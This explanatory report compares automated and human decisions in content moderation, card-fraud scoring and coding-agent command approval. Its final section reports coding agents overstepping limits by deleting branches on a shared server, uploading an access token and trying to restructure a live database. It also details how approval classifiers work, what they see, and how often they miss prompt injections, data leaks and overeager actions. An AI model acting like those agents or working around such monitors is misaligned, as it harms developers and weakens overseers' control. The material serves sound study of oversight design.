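Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose people and models start with the same error rate, and the new models then make 20% fewer mistakes in languages that account for 90% of decisions but 50% more in the rest. Total mistakes fall by 13%, while speakers of the smaller languages get much worse service. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages, but a system can cover a language and still misread its jokes. The Oversight Board (2024), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had already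 warned that weak language and context skills lead to both wrong removals and missed violations.

Meta has also started using AI to help estimate prevalence, which could allow much larger samples. But if the measuring model misses the same posts as the enforcing model, the estimate will be too low. People need to label at least part of each sample independently to detect this error.

### Why platforms are hard to compare

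The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) was supposed to make comparisons easier. It requires online platforms to explain moderation decisions to the people affected and to send those explanations to a public database. Each entry records whether software found the content and whether software made the decision. Platforms must also publish reports with error rates for their automated systems and the results of complaints.

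*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared the database's first 100 days of entries with the platforms' own reports and found large discrepancies. X, formerly Twitter, reported 2.05 million moderation actions over 54 days but sent the database only 466,400 explanations in all 100 days. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because the law exempts deceptive bulk advertising. But 99.8% of X's entries concerned synthetic media, mostly pornography, and this did not match X's own report either.

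The automated share in X's report also depends heavily on what is counted. Software took 36.5% of the actions against posts and 74.3% of those against accounts. The combined figure is roughly 73% because there were about 2 million actions against accounts and only 56,000 against posts. A platform that worked the same way but reported only posts would look half as automated as X did overall.

Some companies report how much of the removed content software flagged, not how much it removed on its own. In the third quarter of 2023, automated flagging accounted for 99.5% of the 894 million comments that YouTube removed. Engadget's *YouTube's appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) reported that software had first flagged 5.3 million of the 5.9 million videos removed at the end of 2019. That is 90%, but YouTube normally sent flagged videos to human reviewers at the time.

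The periods and services covered differ too. TikTok's first report under the law covered a single month. Some of the data in Facebook's report for the first half of 2025 could not be separated from those of Meta's other services (Meta, 2025). An error rate from a relabeled sample, like Meta's, also measures something different from the share of appeals that succeed. These figures are more useful for following one platform over time, if its definitions stay the same, than for ranking several.

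The DSA does provide a useful check on the models by requiring that a person take part in deciding complaints, even if a model made the original decision. If a model decided the complaints alone, a low success rate might mean only that it had repeated its original decisions.

### Disguised posts and false reports

Moderation has adversaries on both sides. Some people want forbidden content to stay up, and others want lawful content to come down.

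People in the first group disguise what they post. Drug sellers use code words and emoji, scammers imitate the web addresses of real shops, and someone reposting a banned video may alter it so that its fingerprint no longer matches. Automatic removal quickly shows them which disguises fail, so they can try several versions and copy whichever stays up.

A disguised post tends to get a lower score. If the score falls only a little, the post goes to the review queue instead of being removed automatically, and a reviewer who knows the slang may recognize it. If the score falls further, no reviewer sees the post unless a user reports it. Meta's 2025 change made the company rely more on such reports for less severe violations, but people who joined a group for the forbidden content are unlikely to report it.

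Members of the second group agree to report the same post or account in the hope that the platform will remove it. If reports raise the classifier's score, enough of them can push a lawful post over the threshold for automatic removal. A platform can prevent this by scoring only the content and using reports just to decide what to look at.

Repeated false reports can also get a lawful video removed when people review the flags. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* says that any logged-in user can flag a video and that people check the flags. If a reviewer wrongly removes a lawful video 2% of the time and 20 reports lead to 20 independent reviews, the chance that at least one review removes it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The platform can avoid most of this risk by recording that a reviewer has cleared the video and ignoring further reports unless something changes.

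Even reports that don't lead to removal take up reviewers' time. Meta's reviewers once spent most of their time on content that users had reported, much of it minor or clearly harmless. Ordering the queue by severity and spread reduces this waste, but it protects some targets of reports less than others, because a widely shared video documenting a war crime ranks high on both measures.

A language model that clears harmless posts from the queue can dismiss thousands of false reports with little human effort. But it can also make disguised violations harder to catch. If a user recognizes and reports a coded drug advertisement, the model may dismiss the report because it fails to detect the code. A platform can limit this by having people review a random sample of dismissed reports, with extra weight on those from users who have been right before.

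The DSA requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit obviously unfounded reports, and then to temporarily stop processing their reports. That works better against one persistent reporter than against a thousand people who each report once. An appeal may eventually restore the post they targeted, but a post about an upcoming protest is of little use if it is restored after the protest has happened.

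## Card payments: the model approves or declines within fixed limits

A shop needs an answer about a card payment while the customer waits, so banks let a learned model decide most of these payments alone, within limits set by fixed rules. In the European Union, one of those limits depends on the recent level of fraud.

### From checkout to answer

When someone buys shoes online, the shop sends the card details and the price to its payment company, called the acquirer. The acquirer sends an authorization request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The network may add its own risk score.

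The bank checks some facts by rule, such as whether the customer has reported the card stolen and whether the account has enough money. Its model then estimates the chance of fraud as a score, using details like the amount, the shop, the device and the card's recent use. Under further rules, the bank typically approves payments with low scores, declines those with very high scores, and asks the customer to authenticate when the score is in between, for example by confirming the purchase in a banking app. The automated answer usually reaches the shop within a few seconds.

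In Europe, the request to authenticate usually comes before the authorization request. The shop's software sends details of the purchase to the bank, which decides whether to ask the customer to authenticate. If the bank gets an unauthenticated authorization request it doesn't trust, it can refuse and tell the shop to try again with authentication. As with risk-based sign-in, the customer completes the extra check, so the bank needs no reviewer.

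People could not review all these payments even if customers were willing to wait. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes that an analyst needs a median of six minutes per case. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) counts about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU plus three neighboring countries). At six minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 6.5 million full-time analysts. Only one payment in 6,500 was fraudulent, so each analyst would see a fraud every four or five months.

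Bank analysts mostly work after a payment has been approved or declined. They investigate suspicious patterns, call customers, block cards, handle disputes and write new rules. Online shops can use analysts earlier, because they have some hours between accepting a payment and shipping the goods.

### An exemption that depends on the fraud rate

EU law normally requires "strong customer authentication" for online payments, which means the customer must prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. One of several exemptions, called transaction risk analysis, lets the customer's bank or the shop's acquirer skip authentication when it scores the payment as low risk.

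The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets conditions in addition to the score. The provider's fraud rate must be at or below a reference rate, the payment must be within a size limit, and the provider must find none of six warning signs, which include unusual spending, an abnormal location and malware. The Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the reference rates.

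| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Maximum fraud rate, remote card payments | Maximum fraud rate, remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Remote payments are those made at a distance, mainly online. A provider calculates its fraud rate for cards by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote card payments over 90 days by the value of all its remote card payments in the same period. The provider must count fraudulent payments even if it recovers the money.

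A provider with €100 million in remote card payments and €80,000 in fraud has a fraud rate of 0.08%. It may use the exemption for a €90 payment but not for a €150 one. It would have to cut fraud to €60,000 to exempt payments of up to €250, and to €10,000 to exempt payments of up to €500.

If the provider's fraud rate goes above the reference rate, it must immediately tell its national regulator and explain how it will bring the rate down. After two consecutive quarters above the reference rate, it must stop using the exemption for payments in that size range. It can resume after one quarter back within the limit, once it has notified the regulator and supplied evidence. Auditors must check the method, the model and the reported fraud rates every year.

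This rule limits a model's authority in an unusual way. It mainly specifies how much fraud is acceptable, whereas the rules on human oversight in credit scoring and Medicare specify who must be involved in a decision. A provider can use a simple or complicated model, but the provider loses the exemption if too much fraud gets through.

The measured rate is an imperfect test of the model because it includes payments that customers authenticated. If a provider authenticates €70 million of payments with 0.04% fraud and exempts €30 million with 0.3% fraud, its overall rate is 0.118%. It keeps the €100 exemption even though fraud on the exempt payments is more than twice the reference rate. Providers must record fraud separately for each exemption, so a regulator who asks for the figures can see this. Counting all payments together can also hurt providers. One person who submitted a question to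 the EBA warned that it would make them much less likely to qualify for the higher limits.

The rule also acts slowly, since a provider whose model starts failing can keep using the exemption for two quarters. The provider is liable for unauthorized payments it has exempted, which gives it a reason to act sooner. But that incentive may be weaker in practice, because customers bore 38% of all losses from card fraud in 2024.

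### What the latest fraud figures show

In 2024, fraud made up 0.091% of the value of remote card payments, according to the EBA and ECB. A single provider with that rate could exempt payments of up to €100, but not up to €250. Across all card payments, including those in shops, the rate was 0.033%.

Risk analysis was the most common exemption for remote card payments, covering about 29% of those made without strong authentication. Fraud on these payments was around 0.09% by value in the first half of 2024 and 0.08% in the second, down from 0.10–0.11% in 2022.

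Payments exempted by risk analysis had about as much fraud as the average remote payment, but authentication had already stopped some of the fraud on the other payments. Among payments without authentication, those exempted by risk analysis had a lower fraud rate than most. In the second half of 2024, the rate was 0.11% for payments exempted for their low value and 0.12% for those the merchant started under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription. These groups contain different kinds of purchase, so the gap doesn't prove that the models select payments well.

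The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. The text of the new Payment Services Regulation, which the Council of the EU (2026) published in April, keeps risk-based exemptions and requires the EBA to write new standards for fraud rates, reporting and audits. The EBA must also specify in those standards how to divide fraud between the customer's bank and the acquirer. A customer's or recipient's bank that fails to monitor a payment for fraud becomes liable for the customer's loss.

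The regulation was not yet law in early November 2026. The member states had adopted their position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still had to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Most of the regulation will apply only 21 months after it enters into force (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), so the 2018 standards should remain in use until at least autumn 2028.

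### Two thresholds and three bands

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large online merchant that scores each order from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approves the 82.1% of orders that score below 500 and declines the 3.2% that score above 617. Analysts review the roughly 15% in between, along with some others selected by fixed rules. The model is the final decider at both ends of the scale and a filter for the whole set of orders.

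The best thresholds again depend on what each mistake costs, which Amarasinghe and colleagues express as a multiple of the order's value, v:

missed fraud = αv

false decline = (β + δλ)v.

The weight α covers the lost goods, a surcharge, and longer-term harm such as attracting more fraudsters. A false decline turns away a legitimate customer. In that formula, β is the chance of losing the sale, δ is the chance of losing the customer for good, and λ is the value of that customer's future orders as a multiple of this one.

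For illustration, let α = 1.5, β = 0.4, δ = 0.1 and λ = 2. On a €100 order, missed fraud then costs €150 and a false decline costs €60. A six-minute review costs €4 if an analyst costs €40 an hour. Analysts refuse 85% of the fraudulent orders they see and wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate ones, which are *PixSim*'s assumptions for cases where a thief has taken over an account. If q is the probability of fraud, the expected costs in euros are:

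- approve: 150q
- decline: 60(1 − q)
- review: 4 + 0.15 × 150q + 0.03 × 60(1 − q)

Approving is cheapest when q is below 4.5%, declining is cheapest above 67%, and review is cheapest in between. These thresholds depend heavily on the size of the order, because every review costs the same €4.

| Order value | Approve | Review | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | below 29% | never | above 29% |
| €20 | below 17% | 17–47% | above 47% |
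| €100 | below 4.5% | 4.5–67% | above 67% |
| €500 | below 2% | 2–71% | above 71% |

The review band also narrows when analysts are less accurate. *PixSim* assumes that analysts refuse only 55% of payments that a fraudster has tricked the customer into making. At that detection rate, a €100 order is worth reviewing only if its fraud probability is between 7% and 43%.

A hypothetical set of 10,000 orders of €100, divided in the same proportions as the real merchant's, illustrates the value of the bands. The merchant approves the 8,210 low-scoring orders, of which we assume 0.2% are fraudulent, and declines the 320 high-scoring ones, of which we assume 80% are fraudulent. It can choose how to handle the 1,470 in the middle, for which we use the 15% fraud rate from the merchant's review data.

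| Treatment of the middle band | Missed fraud | False declines | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | €35,400 | €3,840 | €0 | €39,240 |
| Review all | €7,350 | €6,090 | €5,880 | €19,320 |
| Decline all | €2,400 | €78,840 | €0 | €81,240 |

Reviewing the middle band costs about half as much as approving it and a quarter as much as declining it. Most merchants could do somewhat better than either automatic option by putting a single threshold inside the band. Declining is so expensive here because only 220 of the 1,470 orders are fraudulent, and the merchant would reject 1,250 legitimate orders to stop them.

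False declines are also the easiest cost to underestimate. Missed fraud leads to a dispute over a known amount, but when a declined customer buys the shoes elsewhere, the merchant has no record of why. The estimates of β, δ and λ are therefore much less certain than the cost of the stolen goods. The formula also counts lost revenue instead of lost profit. If the merchant keeps only €20 of each €100 sale, a false decline costs about €12, and the threshold for declining falls from 67% to 22%.

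A bank can do the same calculation with authentication as its middle option. Sending a request to a phone costs very little, so the main drawback is that some legitimate customers give up.

### The payments whose outcome nobody learns

A model needs past examples labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. The labels come mostly from customers, who report payments they didn't make. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes that a purchase can be found fraudulent only if nobody declined it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

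Retraining only on approved payments can make a good model worse. Suppose new accounts place 1,000 late-night orders for gift cards, and 600 are fraudulent. The model declines 900 orders, including 590 of the frauds, and approves the 100 that look safest, 10 of which turn out to be fraudulent. The fraud rate for such orders is then 10% in the approved data, compared with 60% across all 1,000. A new model trained on the approved data may treat late-night gift card orders as fairly safe and approve many more of them, including fraudulent ones that the old model would have declined.

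Labeling every declined payment as fraud trains the next model on the current model's mistakes. If the current model wrongly declines people who shop while traveling, each decline becomes another example of travel fraud, and the next model will be even more likely to decline travelers. Dropping the declined payments or guessing their labels doesn't reveal which ones were fraudulent.

Authentication helps a little, because if a customer confirms a suspicious payment, it goes ahead and the bank eventually learns whether it was fraudulent. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, since the person may be a thief or a legitimate customer who left their phone in another room.

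The most direct remedy is to approve a small random share of the payments that the model would decline. If the merchant in the example approves 2% of its high-scoring orders this way, each approved order counts as 50 in the training data. In general, an order approved with probability π gets a weight of 1/π to make up for the similar orders that the merchant declined.

Out of a million orders, the merchant would normally decline 32,000, but it would approve 640 of these at random. At the assumed fraud rate of 80%, about 512 of the 640 would be fraudulent. After subtracting the sales it saves, the experiment would cost about €69,000, or 3.6% of the merchant's total costs from fraud, false declines and review. The merchant would learn that about 20% of its automatic declines were wrong, give or take about three percentage points. If 60% were wrong instead, the merchant would badly need to know,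 and the experiment would cost much less because most of the approved orders would be good.

The merchant can reduce the cost by leaving out large orders and cards that customers have reported stolen, although it then learns nothing about them. It can also sample more heavily just above the threshold, where a change of policy is most likely, as long as it adjusts the weights.

Fraudsters can exploit random approval by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of approval, someone who tried 100 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one approval. The merchant should therefore make the random choice once per card or account, so that repeated attempts get the same answer. In the EU, a provider can't use the risk-analysis exemption for a payment with any of the six warning signs, so many of these random approvals would still need authentication.

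### What analysts do with a score

When analysts review the middle band, the model usually becomes an advisor, and they see its score beside the order. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this helps. Three professional fraud analysts judged real transactions using the transaction data alone, the data and the model's score, or the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, three common methods that estimate how much each detail of an order raised or lowered its score.

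The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, with the data alone. The score made them faster but less accurate, and explanations restored only part of the lost accuracy. This is weak evidence against the advisor placement because Jesus and colleagues made half of the transactions fraudulent, far more than the analysts normally saw. They also counted every mistake equally, so wrongly declining a €10 order counted as much as approving a €1,000 fraud.

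Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and different transactions. They used the real fraud rate of 15%, weighted mistakes by the cost formula above, and let the analysts escalate doubtful orders to a senior colleague. They increased the sample from 200 or 300 transactions per condition to 500. They also included some random or irrelevant explanations to test whether real ones worked any better.

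The score again sped up decisions, but this time the explanations added no measurable benefit. Their apparent advantage in the earlier study may have come from its artificial setup. Both experiments involved only three analysts from one merchant, so they provide little evidence about how other analysts would respond.

The score is likely to give analysts little help, because they mainly see orders that score between 500 and 617. The model has already approved or declined the clearer cases. The score can still rank the remaining orders, but it is least decisive on them. Analysts may add more by calling the customer or checking whether an address exists than by studying the model's reasons.

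### Choosing between the model and the analyst

A filter with two thresholds sends analysts the cases where the model's prediction is uncertain, even if the analysts are no more accurate than the model on those cases. A method called learning to defer trains a system to estimate whether the model or a particular person is more likely to be right about each case, and to assign the case accordingly.

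Early versions had trouble with limited capacity. As *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* notes, these versions would send every case to one analyst if that analyst was better than everyone else at everything. For example, suppose an excellent analyst is right 95% of the time on all orders, and a junior one is right 90% of the time on easy orders and 60% on hard ones. There are 100 easy orders and 100 hard ones, and each analyst has time for 100. The team gets 155 right if the excellent analyst takes the easy orders, but 185 if she takes the hard ones.

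Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, propose a system for assigning cases to analysts with limited capacity. It learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to make a mistake on a given kind of case. A solver then assigns the cases to minimize the total expected cost of errors within each analyst's capacity. Training the system requires only one analyst's opinion on each past case, far fewer opinions than methods that need every analyst to review every case.

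Alves and colleagues tested the system on fraud detection with teams of nine synthetic analysts, programs that imitate human decisions. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) provides a larger set of 50 synthetic analysts and 300 test scenarios, because no public dataset had real analysts' decisions on fraud. Tests with synthetic analysts can compare methods for assigning work, but they can't show how tired or hurried people would respond to the assignments. A real analyst who gets only the hardest orders might also become slower or less accurate than her record predicts.

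Review capacity matters even without such a system. The standard team in *PixSim* has six analysts, and the alerts would keep five of them busy. If half the team is away, the remaining three can handle at most 60% of the alerts, and the merchant or bank must choose which to review. A smaller order can be more worth reviewing than a larger one if it is more likely to be fraudulent. With the costs used earlier, reviewing a €100 order with a 29% chance of fraud saves about €31 compared with the better automatic decision, while reviewing a €500 order with a 5% chance saves about €19.

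Missing outcomes cause trouble here too, because the system needs to know when each analyst was wrong. An analyst who approves too many payments will build up a record of missed frauds, but one who declines too many may look perfect, because nobody finds out which declined customers were honest. A system trained on those records would send the overcautious analyst more work.

### How fraudsters adapt

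Fraudsters respond to each layer of the pipeline. Some test large numbers of stolen card details to find those that still work, and others favor payments less likely to need authentication. The EBA (2025) reports that new types of fraud often target exempt payments or manipulate customers into authenticating the payment themselves. Compared with domestic payments, card fraud rates were also about 17 times higher when the payee's provider was outside the EEA, where the law may not require authentication.

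The average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76, about twice the average for all card payments but still small enough for the €100 exemption. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may choose such amounts to avoid detection or authentication. As with an AI agent's split refunds, a bank can set fixed limits on the number of attempts or the total spent on a card.

Fraud is harder for a model to detect when the customer has been manipulated into paying, because the payment comes from the customer's usual phone and location and the customer confirms it. This type of fraud rose from about 6% of card fraud by value in 2022 to 9% in late 2024. In credit transfers, its share rose from 65% to 74% in a single year. A model trained mainly to recognize strangers using stolen cards would become less useful as the share of fraud involving manipulated customers grew.

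Fraud rates can also change quickly within one category. Customers can put a shop on a list of trusted payees and pay it without authenticating. Fraud on remote card payments of this kind fell from 0.19% of their value in late 2022 to 0.02% in late 2024, so a model trained on the older data might greatly overestimate the risk.

These figures show how fast fraud changes, but not how fast any particular model loses accuracy, because banks changed their models, rules and authentication during the same period. A bank can measure that loss by continuing to score payments with an old copy of its model, without using those scores to make decisions. Each month, the bank compares these scores with the outcomes of recent payments, including the random approvals. If the old copy detects 80% of fraud in its first month and 60% in its sixth, at the same rate of false alarms, the bank has a reasonable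 idea of how often to retrain.

Retraining very often is a problem because customers may not notice a fraudulent payment until they read their monthly statement. A model trained on last week's payments would learn to treat much of that week's fraud as legitimate.

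## Coding agents: a model replaces the person who approves commands

A coding agent takes a request in plain language, such as "fix the failing login test", then reads files, edits code and runs commands on the developer's computer until it has finished. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Coding agents started out with a person approving nearly every step. In spring 2026 both companies let developers hand these approvals to a second model, and in August Anthropic began making this the default.

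### Why coding agents ask for permission

An agent's commands can do much of what the developer could do, including things the developer never wanted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists incidents from Anthropic's own experience. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic calls these agents overeager, meaning they tried to help but went further than the user would have allowed. An agent can also misjudge what a command will affect or follow a prompt injection.

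Claude Code originally asked users to approve every file change and every command as a safeguard, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users approved 93% of these requests in the March figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate was 97% by August.

Like the override rates for hospital alerts, these approval rates are weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of command prompts. This difference is stronger evidence, but users may also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way.

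*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in surveys, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

Many developers avoid prompts by writing allow-rules, which let certain commands run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. In the first case, almost half of all users removed most of the protection, and in the second, about a quarter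 did. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission prompts switched off.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with the safeguards off.

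The fair comparison for an automatic approver is with what developers actually do. They read some commands carefully, approve others out of habit, allow others through broad rules, and sometimes run commands with no checks at all.

### Auto mode, from request to fallback

Anthropic's auto mode replaces the approval prompts in Claude Code. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", a request taken from Anthropic's incident log. The agent first lists the branches, which changes nothing, so fixed rules let the command run without a model checking it.

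The developer's own rules also apply at this point. A deny-rule blocks an action in every mode, and a narrow allow-rule, such as one for running the project's tests, still lets an action skip the model's review. But auto mode ignores any allow-rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, including rules for Python, because such rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the model.

The agent can also normally edit files inside the project without review. Anthropic's reason is that the developer can inspect the edits afterwards through version control. Anthropic's current documentation makes an exception for a list of protected files.

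Now the agent issues a command to delete every branch on the shared server whose name matches a pattern. Shell commands like this go to the classifier, a separate language model, unless a rule has already decided whether to allow them. Web requests, most uses of outside tools and edits outside the project go to the classifier too.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a single yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the command, the command runs. Flagged commands go to the second stage, which reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

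The classifier's instructions list what to block, what to exempt, and how to judge whether the user authorized an action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. Here the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine, so the classifier should block the command.

Claude Code then returns the denial to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route instead of another way to do the same thing. The agent might delete only the local branches, or ask which ones the developer meant. The developer can override many blocks, but has to name the specific danger. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't identify the branch whose history the agent may overwrite.

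After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets prompts again. In March, Claude Code shut down unattended sessions that reached this limit, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue. It also refuses an action if the classifier returns no verdict, so this part of the system fails closed.

This moves the person from the start of the pipeline to the end. The classifier is the final decider for every command it allows. The first stage is a filter, and the commands it sends for a further check go through another round of the same model. A developer hears about a command only if the agent asks, a rule requires it, or the classifier blocks something.

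### Why the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Claude Code removes everything the agent wrote about those actions. An agent trying to finish a task can generate a persuasive argument for a bad command, for example that the user implicitly approved it earlier. Anthropic wanted the classifier to judge the command without seeing such arguments.

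Claude Code also removes the results of the agent's actions, such as the contents of a file or web page, from the classifier's input. This keeps a prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a web page, from reaching the classifier directly. The injection can still reach the agent, so a separate program scans incoming material and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

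When Anthropic also let the classifier read the agent's messages and the results, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced it. When it could read only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a job on a shared cluster and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or guessed. Anthropic has since restored a few facts from safer sources. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for such work itself and passes the result to the classifier.

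### What the second stage costs

Anthropic's March figures show the errors after each stage. The company measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
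| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Like the human reviewer in a filter, the second stage can release only actions that the first stage flagged. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the second stage releases about 810 harmless ones and one dangerous one.

One reason to add the second stage, despite the extra misses, is to keep developers from going back to clicking "approve". A needless block may delay the agent by only a few seconds, while a missed dangerous command could destroy a database, but needless blocks add up. With the first stage alone, a session with 200 harmless actions would have about 17 of them, close to the limit of 20 at which the developer starts getting prompts again. With both stages, it would have about one.

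The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases, of which the model missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. It concluded that auto mode was a big improvement for people who had been skipping all checks but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully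 approve every action.

### Auto-review: a sandbox first, then a reviewer

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in the project and run commands, but can't use the network or write outside the project. If a command needs more access, Codex must request approval. With Auto-review on, the request goes to a second Codex agent that only decides whether the command should run.

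Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have prompted the user under manual approval. Instead they went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

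Three prompts in 10,000 actions should cause very little fatigue, but the user now sees only actions the reviewer has refused, not those it wrongly approved. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, a user can authorize one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again.

The two products differ most in what they leave unreviewed and what their models read.

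| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a model's review | Reading, most edits in the project, commands that a narrow rule allows | Anything the sandbox permits, including commands |
| What the reviewing model reads | The user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's instruction file | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its actions and their results |
| When repeated denials stop the agent | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |

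OpenAI's reviewer can read the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up, so it could find out who owns a job on a shared cluster. But it also reads outside text that may contain an injection, and explanations that may be persuasive but wrong. Neither company has published a test that isolates this choice across both products, so it is hard to tell which design is better.

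In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of artificial prompt injections in three categories of attack, but only 90.2% when the test also included deleting and tampering with data. OpenAI considers most of the additional attacks that the reviewer missed too minor to block.

Auto-review therefore missed about 10% of overeager actions and auto mode missed 17%, but these numbers don't show that Auto-review is better, because OpenAI invented its test cases and Anthropic collected real ones. Auto mode's miss rate was also much lower on artificial cases, although those involved a different kind of harm.

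### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

In August 2026 Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and auto mode. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved.

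Testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed.

Those six give a rare measurement of what a person adds behind a model. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, which happens to be the rate assumed for unflagged requests in the worked example at the start. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester for every command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, and each tester would still have had to answer every prompt.

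The testers also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue among the cases here, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

There are good reasons not to take 13.6% as the rate for developers at work. Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The testers worked in a prepared environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a bad approval wouldn't have harmed them. Each saw only one planted command, so the test can't show whether people become more alert after a close call. Dangerous commands were so rare in the test that the low-prevalence effect probably also lowered the catch rate, although they are probably even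 rarer in real work.

The test may also have overstated auto mode's performance. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode is known to be weak on commands that might be fine if the user had agreed to them. The published comparison also omits how many harmless commands each side would have refused, and an approver that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Even so, these problems don't easily explain such a wide gap. If developers protecting their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half of auto mode's share. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through and asks for more independent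 confirmation.

### What real sessions can and can't show

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded any harm for severity and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

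This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose developers run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 20 in each mode end in serious harm. If the safety systems flag 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all 20 harmful ones in each mode, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often just because they run longer.

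Developers also chose their own mode. Those working on live systems may have kept manual approval because the stakes were higher, as Anthropic advises. If so, serious harm would be more common in manual sessions regardless of who approved the commands. To separate the effect of the approval mode from the effect of the type of work, Anthropic could assign the starting mode at random and count serious harm in all sessions, or in a random sample of them.

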